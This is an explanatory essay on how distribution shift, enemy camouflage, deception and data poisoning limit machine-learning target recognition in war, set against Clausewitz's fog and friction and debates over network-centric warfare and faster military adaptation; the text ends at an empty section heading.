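# Machine learning in war when the enemy changes or hides the data

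## Distribution shift, fog and friction explained

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples rather than written rules. To make a program that distinguishes tanks from trucks, engineers collect thousands of pictures of both, label each one, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The resulting model is used to classify pictures that nobody has labelled yet. Armed forces use these models to search drone and satellite imagery, sort radar and radio signals, and help steer weapons. Software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data is called automatic target recognition.

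A machine learning model works best when new data resembles the data it was trained on. In civilian life, new data mostly differs by accident, such as when the season changes or a camera lens wears. In war, the enemy also alters or hides the data deliberately, using nets, paint, decoys, jammers and radio silence. Statisticians call such changes distribution shift, and the older military terms "fog" and "friction" cover many of the same problems.

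### Training, testing and the shared distribution

Suppose an army trains a detector on aerial pictures of a desert, in which every vehicle is either a tank or a truck. Call a picture x and its right answer y. The distribution of the data, written P(x, y), describes how often each pairing of picture and answer turns up. Training makes the average penalty for wrong answers on the n collected examples as small as possible:

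(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model and L is the penalty. The army cares about a different average, taken over all the pictures the detector will process in use. As Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, the first average approaches the second with enough examples, provided that the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data.

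Before fielding the detector, engineers test it on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. This test can catch a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it misses any flaw that the training and test pictures share, and pictures from the same collection effort have much in common. The best-known illustration is a tale that the US Army photographed a forest without tanks in the early morning and with tanks at noon, and ended up with a classifier that recognised shadows. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, presents the tale as fact, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation by the essayist Gwern, concludes that it probably never happened.

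The textbook gives a better example, drawn from first-hand experience. A start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men took blood samples from patients and, for comparison, from healthy university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease, but those differences would not help it diagnose real patients.

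Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often make the "closed-world assumption" that training, test and run-time data all share one distribution. Safety engineers limit the damage by defining an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which their guarantees about the system apply. Even within that range, the training data covers some conditions sparsely, such as a traffic sign that appears in only a handful of images. Defining the range is harder for an army than for a car maker because the army's opponent will help to choose the conditions.

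### Snow, a new mixture, and trucks that fire rockets

The distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the chance of an answer given the picture, and P(x | y) is the chance of a picture given the answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses these terms to distinguish the three standard kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays the same.

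Suppose the army moves its detector to a snowbound front. The pictures now show white ground, low sun and snow on the vehicles, but a tank should still be labelled a tank. This is *covariate shift*, in which P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a camera system that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The causes they list include faulty sensors, unexpected weather and a move to a new region. Another, which especially affects armies, is that some data are too dangerous to collect, so the training set has few examples of those situations from the start.

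A standard repair is to weight each training picture by how much more common such pictures are in the new place than in the old, β(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x), and train again. As D2L explains, this requires new pictures but no new labels, and a simple classifier that separates old pictures from new ones can estimate the ratio. But the method works only if the old data include pictures like the new ones. If the old data show only desert, P_old(x) is zero for pictures of snow, so their weight would be infinite and there are none in the training data to apply it to. An army moving from desert to snow therefore needs labelled pictures from the snow.

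Suppose a detector is trained on images in which half the vehicles are tanks, then used farther along the front, where only one in twenty is. Tanks and trucks look the same as before, but the proportions have changed. This is *label shift*, in which P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. To use invented figures, suppose the detector reports "tank" for 90% of tanks and 10% of trucks in both places. Nine in ten of its "tank" reports are right when tanks and trucks are equally common, but only about a third are right when one vehicle in twenty is a tank.

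Engineers can correct for this too, using the detector's error rates from testing. If it reports "tank" for 14% of the vehicles on the new front, the true share of tanks, p, must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.14, which gives p = 5%. But this correction assumes that tanks still look the same to the detector as they did in testing. If the enemy covers its tanks with camouflage netting so that the detector picks up only 45% of them instead of 90%, the reports fall to about 12%. The same equation then gives a share of roughly 2.5%, and the staff would conclude that half the enemy's tanks had left.

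Then the enemy starts firing rockets from ordinary civilian trucks. From the air, a covered launcher looks like a truck full of flour, so the images stay the same but the correct label changes. "Truck" no longer reliably means "not a target". This is *concept shift*: P(y | x) changes and, in the pure case, P(x) does not, so monitoring the inputs gives no warning. For a sudden change of this kind, D2L can recommend little better than collecting new labels and training from scratch, though it adds that extreme cases are rare and most concepts drift slowly. Its examples of slow drift come from advertising, news and traffic cameras, whereas an army can change what its trucks carry overnight. New labels may not fix the detector either, because they can't separate two trucks that look identical. They can only show how often a truck turns out to be a launcher.

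Terms for the types of shift vary across the literature. Tamang and colleagues use two categories, covariate and semantic shift, and put new classes in the second, such as a fox shown to a classifier for dogs and cats. Hodge and colleagues use a new class to illustrate label shift. Under either scheme, the truck-mounted launcher might count as a new kind of object rather than an old one with a new meaning. Every repair starts from an assumption about what stayed the same. Without such an assumption, according to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), meaningful prediction of the new labels is not feasible.

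### Shift that seeks out the errors

*Natural shift* has causes unconnected with the model, such as snow, which falls both on scenes the detector handles well and on scenes it handles badly. Testing the model on a representative sample of the new conditions therefore gives a fair idea of how much its performance will suffer. *Adversarial shift* is a change that an opponent causes on purpose, often in response to the model. Suppose the detector misses tanks parked tight against farm buildings, and one in fifty tanks in the test pictures is parked that way. Under natural shift, the detector would miss about 2% of tanks because of this flaw. If enemy crews discovered the flaw, they could park against farm buildings deliberately, and the detector could miss most of their tanks.

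Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave an early formal treatment of the problem in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Their main case was spam, but they also mentioned the camouflage of targets against aerial surveillance. They argued that methods for tracking a slowly changing world do not solve the problem, because those methods do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself".

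Dalvi and colleagues described the contest as a game. The classifier adds up the evidence from each feature of an input and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The adversary can alter features, each at some cost, and looks for the set of alterations that brings the total below the threshold at the lowest cost, which the paper calls the "minimum cost camouflage". The adversary uses it if the cost is less than the gain from escaping detection, and otherwise leaves the item alone. A spammer will not garble an advertisement so badly that it no longer sells anything, and presumably a tank crew will not disguise a tank so thoroughly that it cannot fight. The defender then builds a classifier that accounts for the disguise, the adversary adapts to the new classifier, and the cycle repeats.

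The game fits war imperfectly. Each side fully knows the other's costs, which Dalvi and colleagues thought unlikely in practice. The adversary can alter only the items the classifier is meant to catch, and gains nothing from a false alarm. That is reasonable for spam, since a spammer gains nothing when a genuine email lands in the junk folder, but an army gains a great deal when its enemy fires a missile at a plywood tank.

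An opponent can learn to fool a model without having a copy of the software. *Dive into Deep Learning* (D2L) gives the example of a lender whose model predicts that applicants in Oxford shoes will repay their loans and applicants in sneakers will default. Once the lender acts on these predictions, all the applicants start wearing Oxfords. Crews can learn in much the same way by noticing which vehicles get hit.

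### Withheld data and false data

*Data denial* means keeping the other side from collecting useful data, by silence, concealment, jamming or shooting down its drones. *Deception* means feeding it false data through decoys, disguise or fake radio traffic. Hiding a tank in a barn is denial, while disguising it as a haystack is deception. Plenty of real camouflage does some of each.

For a model in use, denial means fewer or worse inputs. A tank detector reports nothing from under smoke, and someone may wrongly conclude that there are no tanks there. Deception gives the model a clear but misleading input, and when it works, the model returns a wrong answer with high confidence.

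The effects on the next round of training arrive later and are harder to notice. After months of denial, the pictures from the front used to train the next version over-represent careless crews, poor hiding places and clear weather, so the new model will be best at finding the troops who hide badly. Deception can also corrupt the training data. Decoy tanks that analysts expose make useful training examples, but any they miss are archived as real tanks and train the next model to mistake similar decoys for tanks.

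The US standards agency, NIST (2025), makes a similar distinction in classifying attacks on machine learning. Evasion alters the inputs to a finished model, while poisoning corrupts what a model learns from. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training set by inserting or modifying samples. An army that gathers its training data on the battlefield gives its opponent some of that control without a break-in. Bad labels can also weaken safeguards. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, which performed clearly worse overall when the training labels were unreliable.

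### Clausewitz on fog and friction

The older terms, fog and friction, come from Clausewitz, a Prussian general of the Napoleonic era. He wrote in *On War* that war is "the province of uncertainty" and that three-quarters of what a commander must reckon with is more or less hidden in cloud. Fog usually means this uncertainty about where forces are, what they can do and what they intend. In Clausewitz's simile, commanders plan in a twilight that, like fog or moonshine, often gives things "exaggerated dimensions and an unnatural appearance", so fog distorts as well as hides. He warned that much of the information received in war is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful. More information does not always help, because it arrives piece by piece and each piece unsettles the plan, which can leave a better-informed commander feeling less certain.

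Friction is Clausewitz's word for whatever separates real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote, and he compared this to a traveller who expects an easy last stretch on a good road but finds no fresh horses, then hills, then bad roads in the dark. Such troubles multiply in an army because any one of its members can cause a delay. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and literal fog can keep a battery from firing at the right moment. In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, Clausewitz groups danger, exertion, information and friction under a single "general friction", so the fog is one part of it.

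Rain and tired horses cause what a statistician would call natural shift, a change in the data that no adversary intends. Clausewitz treats the enemy separately, although friction in its wider sense includes the enemy's reactions. He argued that the mechanical arts work on inanimate matter, while war is waged "against a living and reacting force", and he blamed constant errors on the search for laws like those of the dead material world. Dalvi and colleagues made nearly the same complaint about their own field, writing that essentially all data mining algorithms assume the source of the data is independent of the data miner's activities.

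Clausewitz thought that some things in war could be learned. He wrote that the data are more distinct and mostly visible in the lower ranks, that theory is easier for tactics than for strategy, and that study helps when an activity deals with the same objects repeatedly. Spotting vehicles in pictures is among the most repetitive tasks in military judgment, so learning from past examples should work there if it works anywhere in war.

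### The question and four answers

How far anyone can rely on a system that learns from the past depends partly on how much of the future data an opponent controls. The enemy decides where its vehicles stand, what they look like and whether they transmit, but it does not control the terrain or the weather. It can hide the heat of a running engine, but doing so has drawbacks.

Information dominance is the hope behind the American doctrine of network-centric warfare. Its advocates expect a side with enough linked sensors and computing power to see through most of the enemy's attempts to hide. Theorists of friction expect uncertainty to outlast every new technology, and *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) extends this view to AI. Students of deception hold that false data are easier to make than to expose, so each new sensor or model gives a clever enemy one more thing to fool.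 Advocates of fast adaptation accept that models will fail and expect the advantage to go to the side that notices first and retrains soonest.

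## Two hopeful views: superior information and faster learning

### Owens and the system of systems

In the mid-1990s, the American armed services planned and paid for radars, data links and guided missiles separately. Admiral William Owens, then their second-highest officer, argued in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996) that these purchases were growing together into a single system that would change how much a commander could know.

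The system had three kinds of parts. Sensors would gather intelligence and keep track of friendly forces. Communications and computers would turn the results into understanding and then into orders, which precision weapons would carry out. Together they would give commanders "dominant battle space knowledge", which in Owens's description ran from automated target recognition to knowledge of the opponent's plans. The two ends of that range differ greatly, because a guess about what an enemy general intends is much harder to check than a label on a picture of a tank.

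Owens expected this knowledge to improve both each strike and the choice of the next one. A staff that knows where the enemy is can pick the right force for each task and strike sooner and from farther away. Its sensors then show what the strike did, which helps the staff choose the next one. If the staff repeats these steps fast enough, the opponent is still reacting to one strike when the next arrives. Soldiers call this operating inside the enemy's decision cycle.

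When critics said that fog and friction never go away, Owens replied that he was promising neither omniscience nor weapons that always work. He wrote that "what counts in war is the relative influence" of fog and friction on the two sides, and that the side that cuts its own share significantly will win. This is easier to defend than a promise of perfect sight. A staff that is wrong about a third of the enemy's units may still win comfortably if the enemy is wrong about two-thirds of its units. But the argument also exposes a weakness in Owens's case, because an opponent could cancel the American advantage by making the Americans about as confused as itself, without blinding them completely.

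Other critics said that the system suited only a war like Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, with its open desert and inept opponent. Owens granted that an enemy is harder to see in a city or a jungle, but reasonably said this was no reason to stop looking. He did not estimate how much of the advantage would remain there. In response to fears of hacking, he said the system had redundancy, so if an attacker broke one part, the rest would work around the damage or "gracefully degrade". Redundancy helps less when all the sensors are working properly but looking at a good decoy.

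### From shared pictures to combat power

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, popularized the term "network-centric warfare" in an article in the January 1998 issue of *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute. They drew much of their argument from business, where firms had used computer networks to get ahead of their competitors. In a reply titled *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes, a Marine colonel, read them as predicting "total dominance on the battlefield" for whoever owned the network.

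Hammes was a hostile reader, and the fuller statement of the theory is more careful. *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), by Alberts, Garstka and Stein, defines its subject as a way of fighting that generates more combat power "by networking sensors, decision makers, and shooters". In 2001 the Defense Department gave Congress a short version of the reasoning, which AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, later summarised. It argued that a well-networked force shares more information, which improves the information and gives everyone a common picture of the battle. That picture was supposed to let units coordinate among themselves and commanders act faster, and all of this together would make the force much more effective.

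Sharing data helps partly because of geometry. The National Academies' *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) gives the example of a single radar, which measures the distance to a target very precisely but its direction less well. With invented numbers, an error of one degree at 100 km moves the target about 1.7 km sideways, while the error in distance might be 50 metres. A second radar that views the target from the side also measures direction less well, but its larger error lies along a different line. Combining the two precise distances can therefore locate the target to within a hundred metres or so, which neither radar could do alone.

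Networking also lets a weapon use its full range. Suppose a ship's missiles can fly 100 km, but the ship can see surface targets only within 30 km, so on its own it can threaten only those targets. If a distant aircraft sends it good enough target positions, the ship can use the same missiles to threaten targets up to 100 km away, which covers about eleven times the area.

The next step in the chain is called self-synchronization. Armies usually fight in bursts. They act, pause to report and plan, then act again on new orders. Cebrowski and Garstka regarded the pauses as wasted combat power. If every battalion can see on its own screen that a neighbour has stalled, the nearest one can cover the gap before headquarters has noticed, and fighting becomes closer to continuous. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, another statement of the theory, defines "speed of command" as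 the conversion of a superior information position into action. The National Academies set the navy a similar goal, "decision superiority", which meant deciding and acting fast enough to limit or eliminate the adversary's options before it could respond.

The Battle of Britain gave Alberts and colleagues a good example. Radar warned the British of German raids, but the decisive advantage came from radar together with the changes it made possible in how commanders controlled their fighters. Alberts and colleagues concluded that technology, organisation and doctrine have to develop together, and that adding computers to an old headquarters achieves little.

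They also devoted an appendix to Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from the computer industry that the value of a network grows roughly with the square of the number of its members. The law rests on the fact that n units can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 units make 45 possible connections and 100 units make 4,950. As an argument about war, it is weaker than it looks. The formula counts connections regardless of whether the information they carry is true, and in a network of 100 units a false report reaches the other 99 as easily as a correct one.

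The book acknowledged that its ideas were unproven. It opened with a list of "myths", the first of which was that its authors were experts, and it called network-centric warfare "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality". It said nobody knew whether the approach would make American forces less vulnerable. Its best reply to sceptics was the modest claim that, even when information is poor, units that share an understanding of what they know and do not know should do better than units "in isolated ignorance". By 2004 the theory had become a key component of the Pentagon's plans for transforming the military, according to *Network Centric Warfare*, a briefing for Congress (Wilson, 2004).

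An obvious objection is that anybody can buy a network. Garstka accepted this in an interview with Military & Aerospace Electronics but answered that American forces had better nodes, meaning better ships, aircraft, sensors and people to connect. That was reasonable to believe around 2000. Much of the later argument depends on whether it is still true.

### Machine learning as the missing interpreter

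Supporters of the 1990s theory knew that it left open how to understand and act on what sensors captured. *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, a collection of papers from 1995, started from the prospect that American sensors might soon capture "almost everything worth seeing" as it happened. Networks could move images quickly, but people still had to look at them. Each new drone or satellite produced more images, and the number of trained analysts did not grow to match.

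Advocates of information dominance now think that machine learning fills this gap. In 2020 the US Air Force tested its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect sensors and weapons across the services. According to the military magazine The Watch, Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said afterwards that the system had combined data from many sources into one usable picture in seconds, which used to take 20 or 30 minutes. Roper expected future combatants to be "saturated with information". This was the old problem, but the proposed solution was now software to sort the information.

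American officials now call the goal "decision advantage," which means deciding better and sooner than the opponent, with AI to find, sort and rank what the sensors collect. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. In the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The campaign struck about 13,000 targets in its first month or so, or very roughly 400 a day.

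These numbers seem to match what Owens wanted in his article, a force that could match weapons to targets faster than an opponent could respond. A headquarters full of people working from maps could not keep up such a pace. The numbers are strong evidence about speed but weaker evidence about knowledge, because a count of targets struck includes anything struck by mistake, and the campaign also hit a school in Minab. The first day of a planned war is a favourable case, too, because buildings don't move and staffs had presumably chosen many of the targets well in advance.

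The stronger argument for machine learning is that it can expose disguises by comparing different kinds of sensor. A camouflage net that hides a tank from a camera may do little to hide its engine's heat or the way its hull reflects radar. If a decoy fools a camera, a heat sensor and a radar half the time each, and these successes are independent, it fools all three only one time in eight. Software can compare the sensor readings for every object in a large area, which analysts could never do by hand. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues described, an adversary looks for the easiest disguise that works. Each extra kind of sensor makes such a disguise harder to produce, until the enemy no longer finds it worthwhile.

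That argument depends heavily on the three checks being independent. A decoy maker who knows about all three sensors can add a heater and a metal reflector, and then a decoy that passes one check will tend to pass the others. Machine learning also adds the weakness of learning from examples. The older network passed along an analyst's opinion, but the new one may pass along the output of a model trained without examples of the enemy's latest paint, and everyone connected to the network receives it within seconds.

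### An advantage that has to be renewed

Owens anticipated part of this. He wrote that opponents would "diligently and intelligently" try to counter the system of systems, and that even real military revolutions, such as Germany's blitzkrieg, gave an advantage that eventually faded. He thought the advantage was worth having while it lasted. He also wrote that better information would let American forces learn faster than their opponents on the battlefield, so the first hopeful view already included the second as a supporting point.

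In *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report from March 2026, Clark, Crone and Patt mainly argue that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better weapons and more firepower. They think improvements in performance often "evaporate before they matter", and they observe that jamming methods, communication links, flight profiles and payloads in Ukraine change over weeks.

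In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an episode of the electronic-warfare podcast From the Crow's Nest, Bryan Clark described where the idea came from. His team wanted to know how Ukraine had held off a much larger army. They concluded that Ukraine had changed faster than Russia, whereas the usual explanations were drones, software and AI. The team then worked with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on what this implied for American investment.

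Clark and colleagues start from the spread of technology. Digital radios, satellite links, cheap sensors and fast processors come out of the commercial telephone and computer industries, and almost anyone can buy them. Both sides are "playing with the same cards", as Clark put it, so he and his colleagues do not share Garstka's confidence in better nodes. They distinguish two kinds of military revolution. In precision strike, one country had the technology first and enjoyed a temporary lead. With railways and telegraphs, every major power had the equipment by the late nineteenth century, but only Prussia built the organisation to exploit it in war, and its armies could concentrate before their opponents could react. Clark and colleagues expect AI and cloud computing to follow the railway pattern.

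The proposal, called "Adaptation in Contact", is a closed loop. Contact with the enemy produces data. Engineers use the data to change tactics, software or equipment. The changes go back to the troops before the enemy can respond, and the next contact shows whether they worked. If the tank detector from earlier starts missing half the tanks because the enemy has covered them with nets, somebody has to notice the drop, collect pictures of netted tanks, label them, retrain the model, test it and install the new version. The adaptation cycle is the time all this takes.

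Cebrowski's speed of command helps a unit act sooner within one battle. Clark and colleagues focus instead on what changes across the whole force between battles, and they point out that an enemy countermeasure can immediately undo a brilliant tactical decision.

They write that their report demonstrates the advantage of faster adaptation analytically. A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how such a result can come about. Suppose that Blue needs two weeks to field a new version of its drones once Red has countered the old one, and that Red needs six weeks to counter each version. In every eight weeks, Blue's drones work for six. In general, a weapon works for this share of the time:

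b / (a + b)

Here a is the time its owner needs to field a new version, and b is the time the opponent needs to counter it. Suppose Red's drones are twice as good as Blue's when they work, but Red takes six weeks to field each version and Blue takes two weeks to counter it. Red's drones then work a quarter of the time, so their average value is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, against 0.75 for Blue. Red's drones would have to be three times as good as Blue's to match that average.

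If Red then learns to do everything in two weeks as well, both sides' drones work half the time, and Red leads two to one because its drones are better. So faster adaptation beats better equipment only while the difference in speed lasts. After that, quality and numbers decide the outcome again. The calculation also assumes that a countermeasure works completely, that there is always another version to try, and that each side can tell what went wrong.

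The paper's example is Ukraine's war at sea. Small teams of operators and engineers kept changing the hulls, payloads and autonomy of their naval drones, using data from each attack. With these boats, a small force kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroyed a number of its ships inside defended ports. This is a good case for the theory, since Ukraine had no comparable fleet and no wonder weapon. But the conditions also made learning easier, because Ukraine chose when to run the next trial and could usually tell whether a boat had reached its target. Feedback on a target detector is much worse, because nobody reports the tanks it missed.

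Clark gave a defensive example on the podcast. When the Houthis in Yemen began attacking ships, American forces used up a lot of expensive munitions shooting down Houthi weapons. Over time they shifted to electronic warfare, guns and cheaper defences, an approach they could sustain. Clark complained that they had waited until the attacks to learn this.

### What slows the loop

Much of *The Quick and the Dead* concerns offices and budgets. Clark and colleagues name three barriers to faster American adaptation. The people who fight are too far from the people who equip them. Military operations are kept separate from intelligence authorities, so data from the battlefield can spend weeks in classification reviews. And the budget depends on predictions of need, which Clark says officials have to make about three years ahead. These arrangements made sense in the Cold War, when a new weapon took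 20 years to build and the main worry was buying the wrong one.

As a remedy, they propose "digital rails": channels that carry raw battlefield data to engineers, simulations that test proposed changes under stress, and secure links that can send an approved update to the front within hours. They want many separate loops rather than one central system, so that a fast-changing drone program doesn't have to wait for a slow-changing submarine program.

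In their view, AI without the rails "simply thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks". Suppose that updating a detector takes one week to collect pictures, one to label them and retrain, eight to test and approve the result, and two to install it. An AI tool that halves the time for labelling and retraining would save half a week out of twelve. Halving the time for tests and approvals would save four weeks. This is why Clark emphasizes moving tests from physical ranges into software.

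This is in some tension with the rest of the argument. According to JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a summary of the podcast in an electronic-warfare journal, Clark holds that meaningful adaptation can happen only through real interaction with a thinking opponent. A simulation contains the countermeasures its designers thought of, so it can catch an update that fails against camouflage the enemy has already used, but it is much less useful for testing against camouflage the enemy has not used yet.

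To make up for the shortage of real opponents, Clark proposes using peacetime encounters as a source of data. Chinese ships and aircraft already test how the United States and China's neighbours respond to pressure short of war, and Clark wants American forces to do the same. They could also stage feints, behaving in ways they never would in combat so that China prepares for the wrong thing. This form of data poisoning seems sensible, but we should expect China to think of it too, in which case some of the data American forces collect will be deliberately misleading.

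The general idea has gained attention in Washington. Clark, in *The Pentagon Chooses Learning over Losing*, welcomed the acquisition reforms that Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 as a recognition that "adaptability trumps performance". Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, compares how different countries buy military AI and similarly concludes that the United States has fallen behind in its institutions rather than in its technology.

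### What would count against each view

The case for information dominance depends on several linked claims, and evidence could disprove any of them. The most damaging finding would be that a side with far more sensors and computing power stayed about as wrong as its opponent about the things it most wanted to find, because they were easy to hide. Showing this would require comparing what the network reported with what was there, for example by counting wrecks and decoys on the ground after the fighting. The number of targets struck per day can't show whether this happened.

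The Iran campaign already casts some doubt on the last step, from superior information to victory. Clark pointed out that after weeks of bombing and thousands of targets hit, Iran could still close the Strait of Hormuz with cheap drones and other precision weapons. If the Americans never found those weapons, that would count against the claim that they had superior information. If they found plenty and Iran had more, that would count only against the belief that superior information is enough to win. A defender of the theory can always reply that the network needed more sensors, but that reply is credible only from people who said beforehand how many would be enough.

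The adaptation view is harder to test. Clark credits Ukraine's survival to faster adaptation and explains the present stalemate by saying that Russia has started to keep up. Both claims may be true, but if success is the only sign of fast adaptation, they would fit almost any outcome. Ukraine also had Western weapons, money and intelligence. A fair test would measure each side's adaptation cycle before looking at the results. If sides with clearly shorter cycles kept losing to sides with more shells and soldiers, the theory would be wrong, or at least much less important than its proponents think.

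A lead in adaptation may also be hard to keep. Buzzard (2026), in *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, draws on more than 30 trips to Ukraine as head of the American and NATO assistance commands. He writes that Russia is changing its tactics, training and force structure in response to the same battlefield. Ryan (2026), in *Fast Following*, gives the example of the Shahed attack drone. Iran designed it, Russia developed it further and built it in quantity, and the United States reverse-engineered it and used the copy against Iran. Ukrainian specialists then went to the Gulf to help shoot down the Iranian originals. If lessons spread in weeks, as Ryan argues, then a side can catch up by copying, and Clark and colleagues' hope for a "potentially insurmountable advantage" looks too optimistic.

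For machine learning in particular, the view also depends on the enemy changing slowly enough for retraining to keep up. If a crew can alter its disguise in a day, and collecting pictures, retraining and testing take at least thirty days, the formula gives 1/(30 + 1), and the detector works about 3% of the time. Fixing this would require either a disguise that is hard for the enemy to change or a model that still works on disguises it has never seen; better budgeting would not be enough.

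## Two doubtful views: lasting friction and cheap deception

### Watts on friction that moves elsewhere

Seeing more and learning faster are both attempts to overcome uncertainty. Watts (2004) argued in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* that no equipment can remove uncertainty, because friction is a permanent part of combat. Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who had led part of the official survey of air power in the 1991 Gulf War, was arguing against Owens, among others.

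Watts traced friction to human limits, scattered information, and combat's tendency to magnify small differences. Frightened and exhausted people ignore some of what reaches them and mistake noise for information, so more data can leave them more confused. Machine learning probably helps most with this problem, since software does not get tired or frightened, but people still have to act on what it reports.

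Watts drew his point about scattered information from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners could never run an economy as efficiently as a market because no office can gather everything that separate people know. Similarly, a headquarters can't gather everything its own units know, and it can gather even less of what the enemy's units know. Some of the information it needs doesn't exist yet, such as a decision the enemy commander will make tomorrow.

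To show how small differences grow, Watts used a simple model of a battle that Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa had built at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Blue has B troops, Red has R, and both lose some in each step:

Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ − Rₙ/2048

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ − Bₙ/512

Each Blue soldier therefore does four times as much damage as each Red soldier. A side calls for reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces pass a set level, waits 70 steps for them to arrive, and withdraws if its situation gets bad enough. When Blue starts with 830 troops, it wins unless Red starts with about 2,700 or more. When Blue starts with 500, a larger starting force doesn't always help Red. Red wins when it starts with 884 troops but loses when it starts with 1,623, and the winner changes several times in between.

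Nothing in the model is random. The reversals come from the decisions to reinforce, which depend on how the battle is going. They generally disappeared when the researchers fixed the reinforcements in advance. Dewar and colleagues warned against assuming that real battles work the same way, while Watts drew a bolder lesson about war. The sharp thresholds may well exaggerate the effect. Still, the model shows that two sides reacting to events can make the outcome very hard to foresee, even for someone who knows all the rules.

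Watts agreed with Owens that the difference in friction between the two sides matters more than the total, but they disagreed about whether technology could keep reducing one side's friction. Watts expected friction to shrink in some places and grow in others, often where nobody was looking. He warned that digital networks would give a skilled enemy new ways to manipulate what American commanders saw. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (Naval War College Review, 2024) likewise argues that new sensors, networks and autonomous systems reduce some kinds of friction and amplify others.

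Watts himself saw a weakness in this case. If friction means everything that separates real war from war on paper, it is hard to imagine a war that would count against the theory. He proposed measuring friction by how long each side takes to decide and how many good options it has left, but he did not produce a reliable number. He also wrote that anyone who denied lasting friction would have to overturn the second law of thermodynamics and Gödel's theorems about the limits of mathematical proof. That goes too far. Neither the law nor the theorems set a minimum on how many tanks a detector will miss, so friction could be permanent and still fall by nine-tenths.

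### Which kinds of chance a model can learn

The historian Alan Beyerchen, who later advised Watts on this part of the argument, had already connected Clausewitz with the mathematics of chaos. A system is linear if doubling the input doubles the output and the whole equals the sum of its parts. In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), Beyerchen argued that Clausewitz saw war as meeting neither condition.

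Beyerchen's main example is Clausewitz's image of an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum released above three equally strong magnets follows a long, intricate path among them. Physics fully determines the path, but nobody can repeat it, because an immeasurably small difference in the starting position changes it. Suppose that an error in a commander's picture of the battle doubles every day. Sensors a thousand times more accurate would then extend a useful forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

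Beyerchen also borrowed three kinds of chance from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, which help show what machine learning can handle. In the first, many small causes add up to a stable pattern, as when thousands of drivers each choose where to park. A model can learn that pattern from examples. In the second, one tiny cause grows into a large effect, which is hard to predict from past examples. In the third, events look like chance only because analysts have studied one part of the world separately from another. For example, a detector trained on pictures of vehicles has no input for the enemy's fuel supply, so if a fuel shortage changes where every tank is parked, the change will look like chance.

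This argument is a strong objection to forecasts of how a campaign will go, but a weaker one to target recognition, because finding a tank in a picture taken a minute ago doesn't require predicting a chaotic battle. Beyerchen also accepted that people can anticipate the general kind of pattern even when they can't predict the details. His simpler observation that war is not chess matters more for target recognition, because an opponent who is losing under the present rules will try to change them.

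### McMaster on planning for certainty

By 2003 the Pentagon had accepted in principle that the fundamental sources of friction would remain. It said so in *Joint Vision 2020*, a statement of future doctrine that Watts quoted with approval. But McMaster (2003) complained in *Crack in the Foundation* that the Pentagon's plans assumed the opposite. McMaster was then an Army lieutenant colonel and later became President Trump's national security adviser.

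McMaster attacked the assumption of "dominant knowledge", partly by quoting its definitions. One of them included the ability to predict the enemy's next actions and the outcomes of combat "with a very high degree of confidence". He also found that the military's new operating concept contradicted itself. It described future enemies as adaptive, determined and hard to predict, then reduced the enemy to a set of nodes and links that American sensors would map. It never explained how the sensors would overcome the difficulties it had just listed.

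McMaster granted that better communications, quick access to imagery and a clear picture of friendly forces had made American units much more agile in Iraq. Friendly units want their headquarters to find them, so they carry transmitters and report their positions, which the enemy avoids doing when it can. Watts had also noticed that Israel's early drones turned out to be most useful for keeping track of Israeli troops. Success in tracking friendly forces is therefore poor evidence that the same network will find an enemy.

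McMaster worried about the kind of force that planners would build if they expected near-certainty. Commanders who trust the picture from their sensors can send small, widely separated units and leave out the reserves that guard against surprise. If the picture is wrong, those units are in more danger than an old-fashioned force would have been. He recommended continuing to buy the sensors while organising and training for their failure.

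### Cheaper prediction and harder judgment

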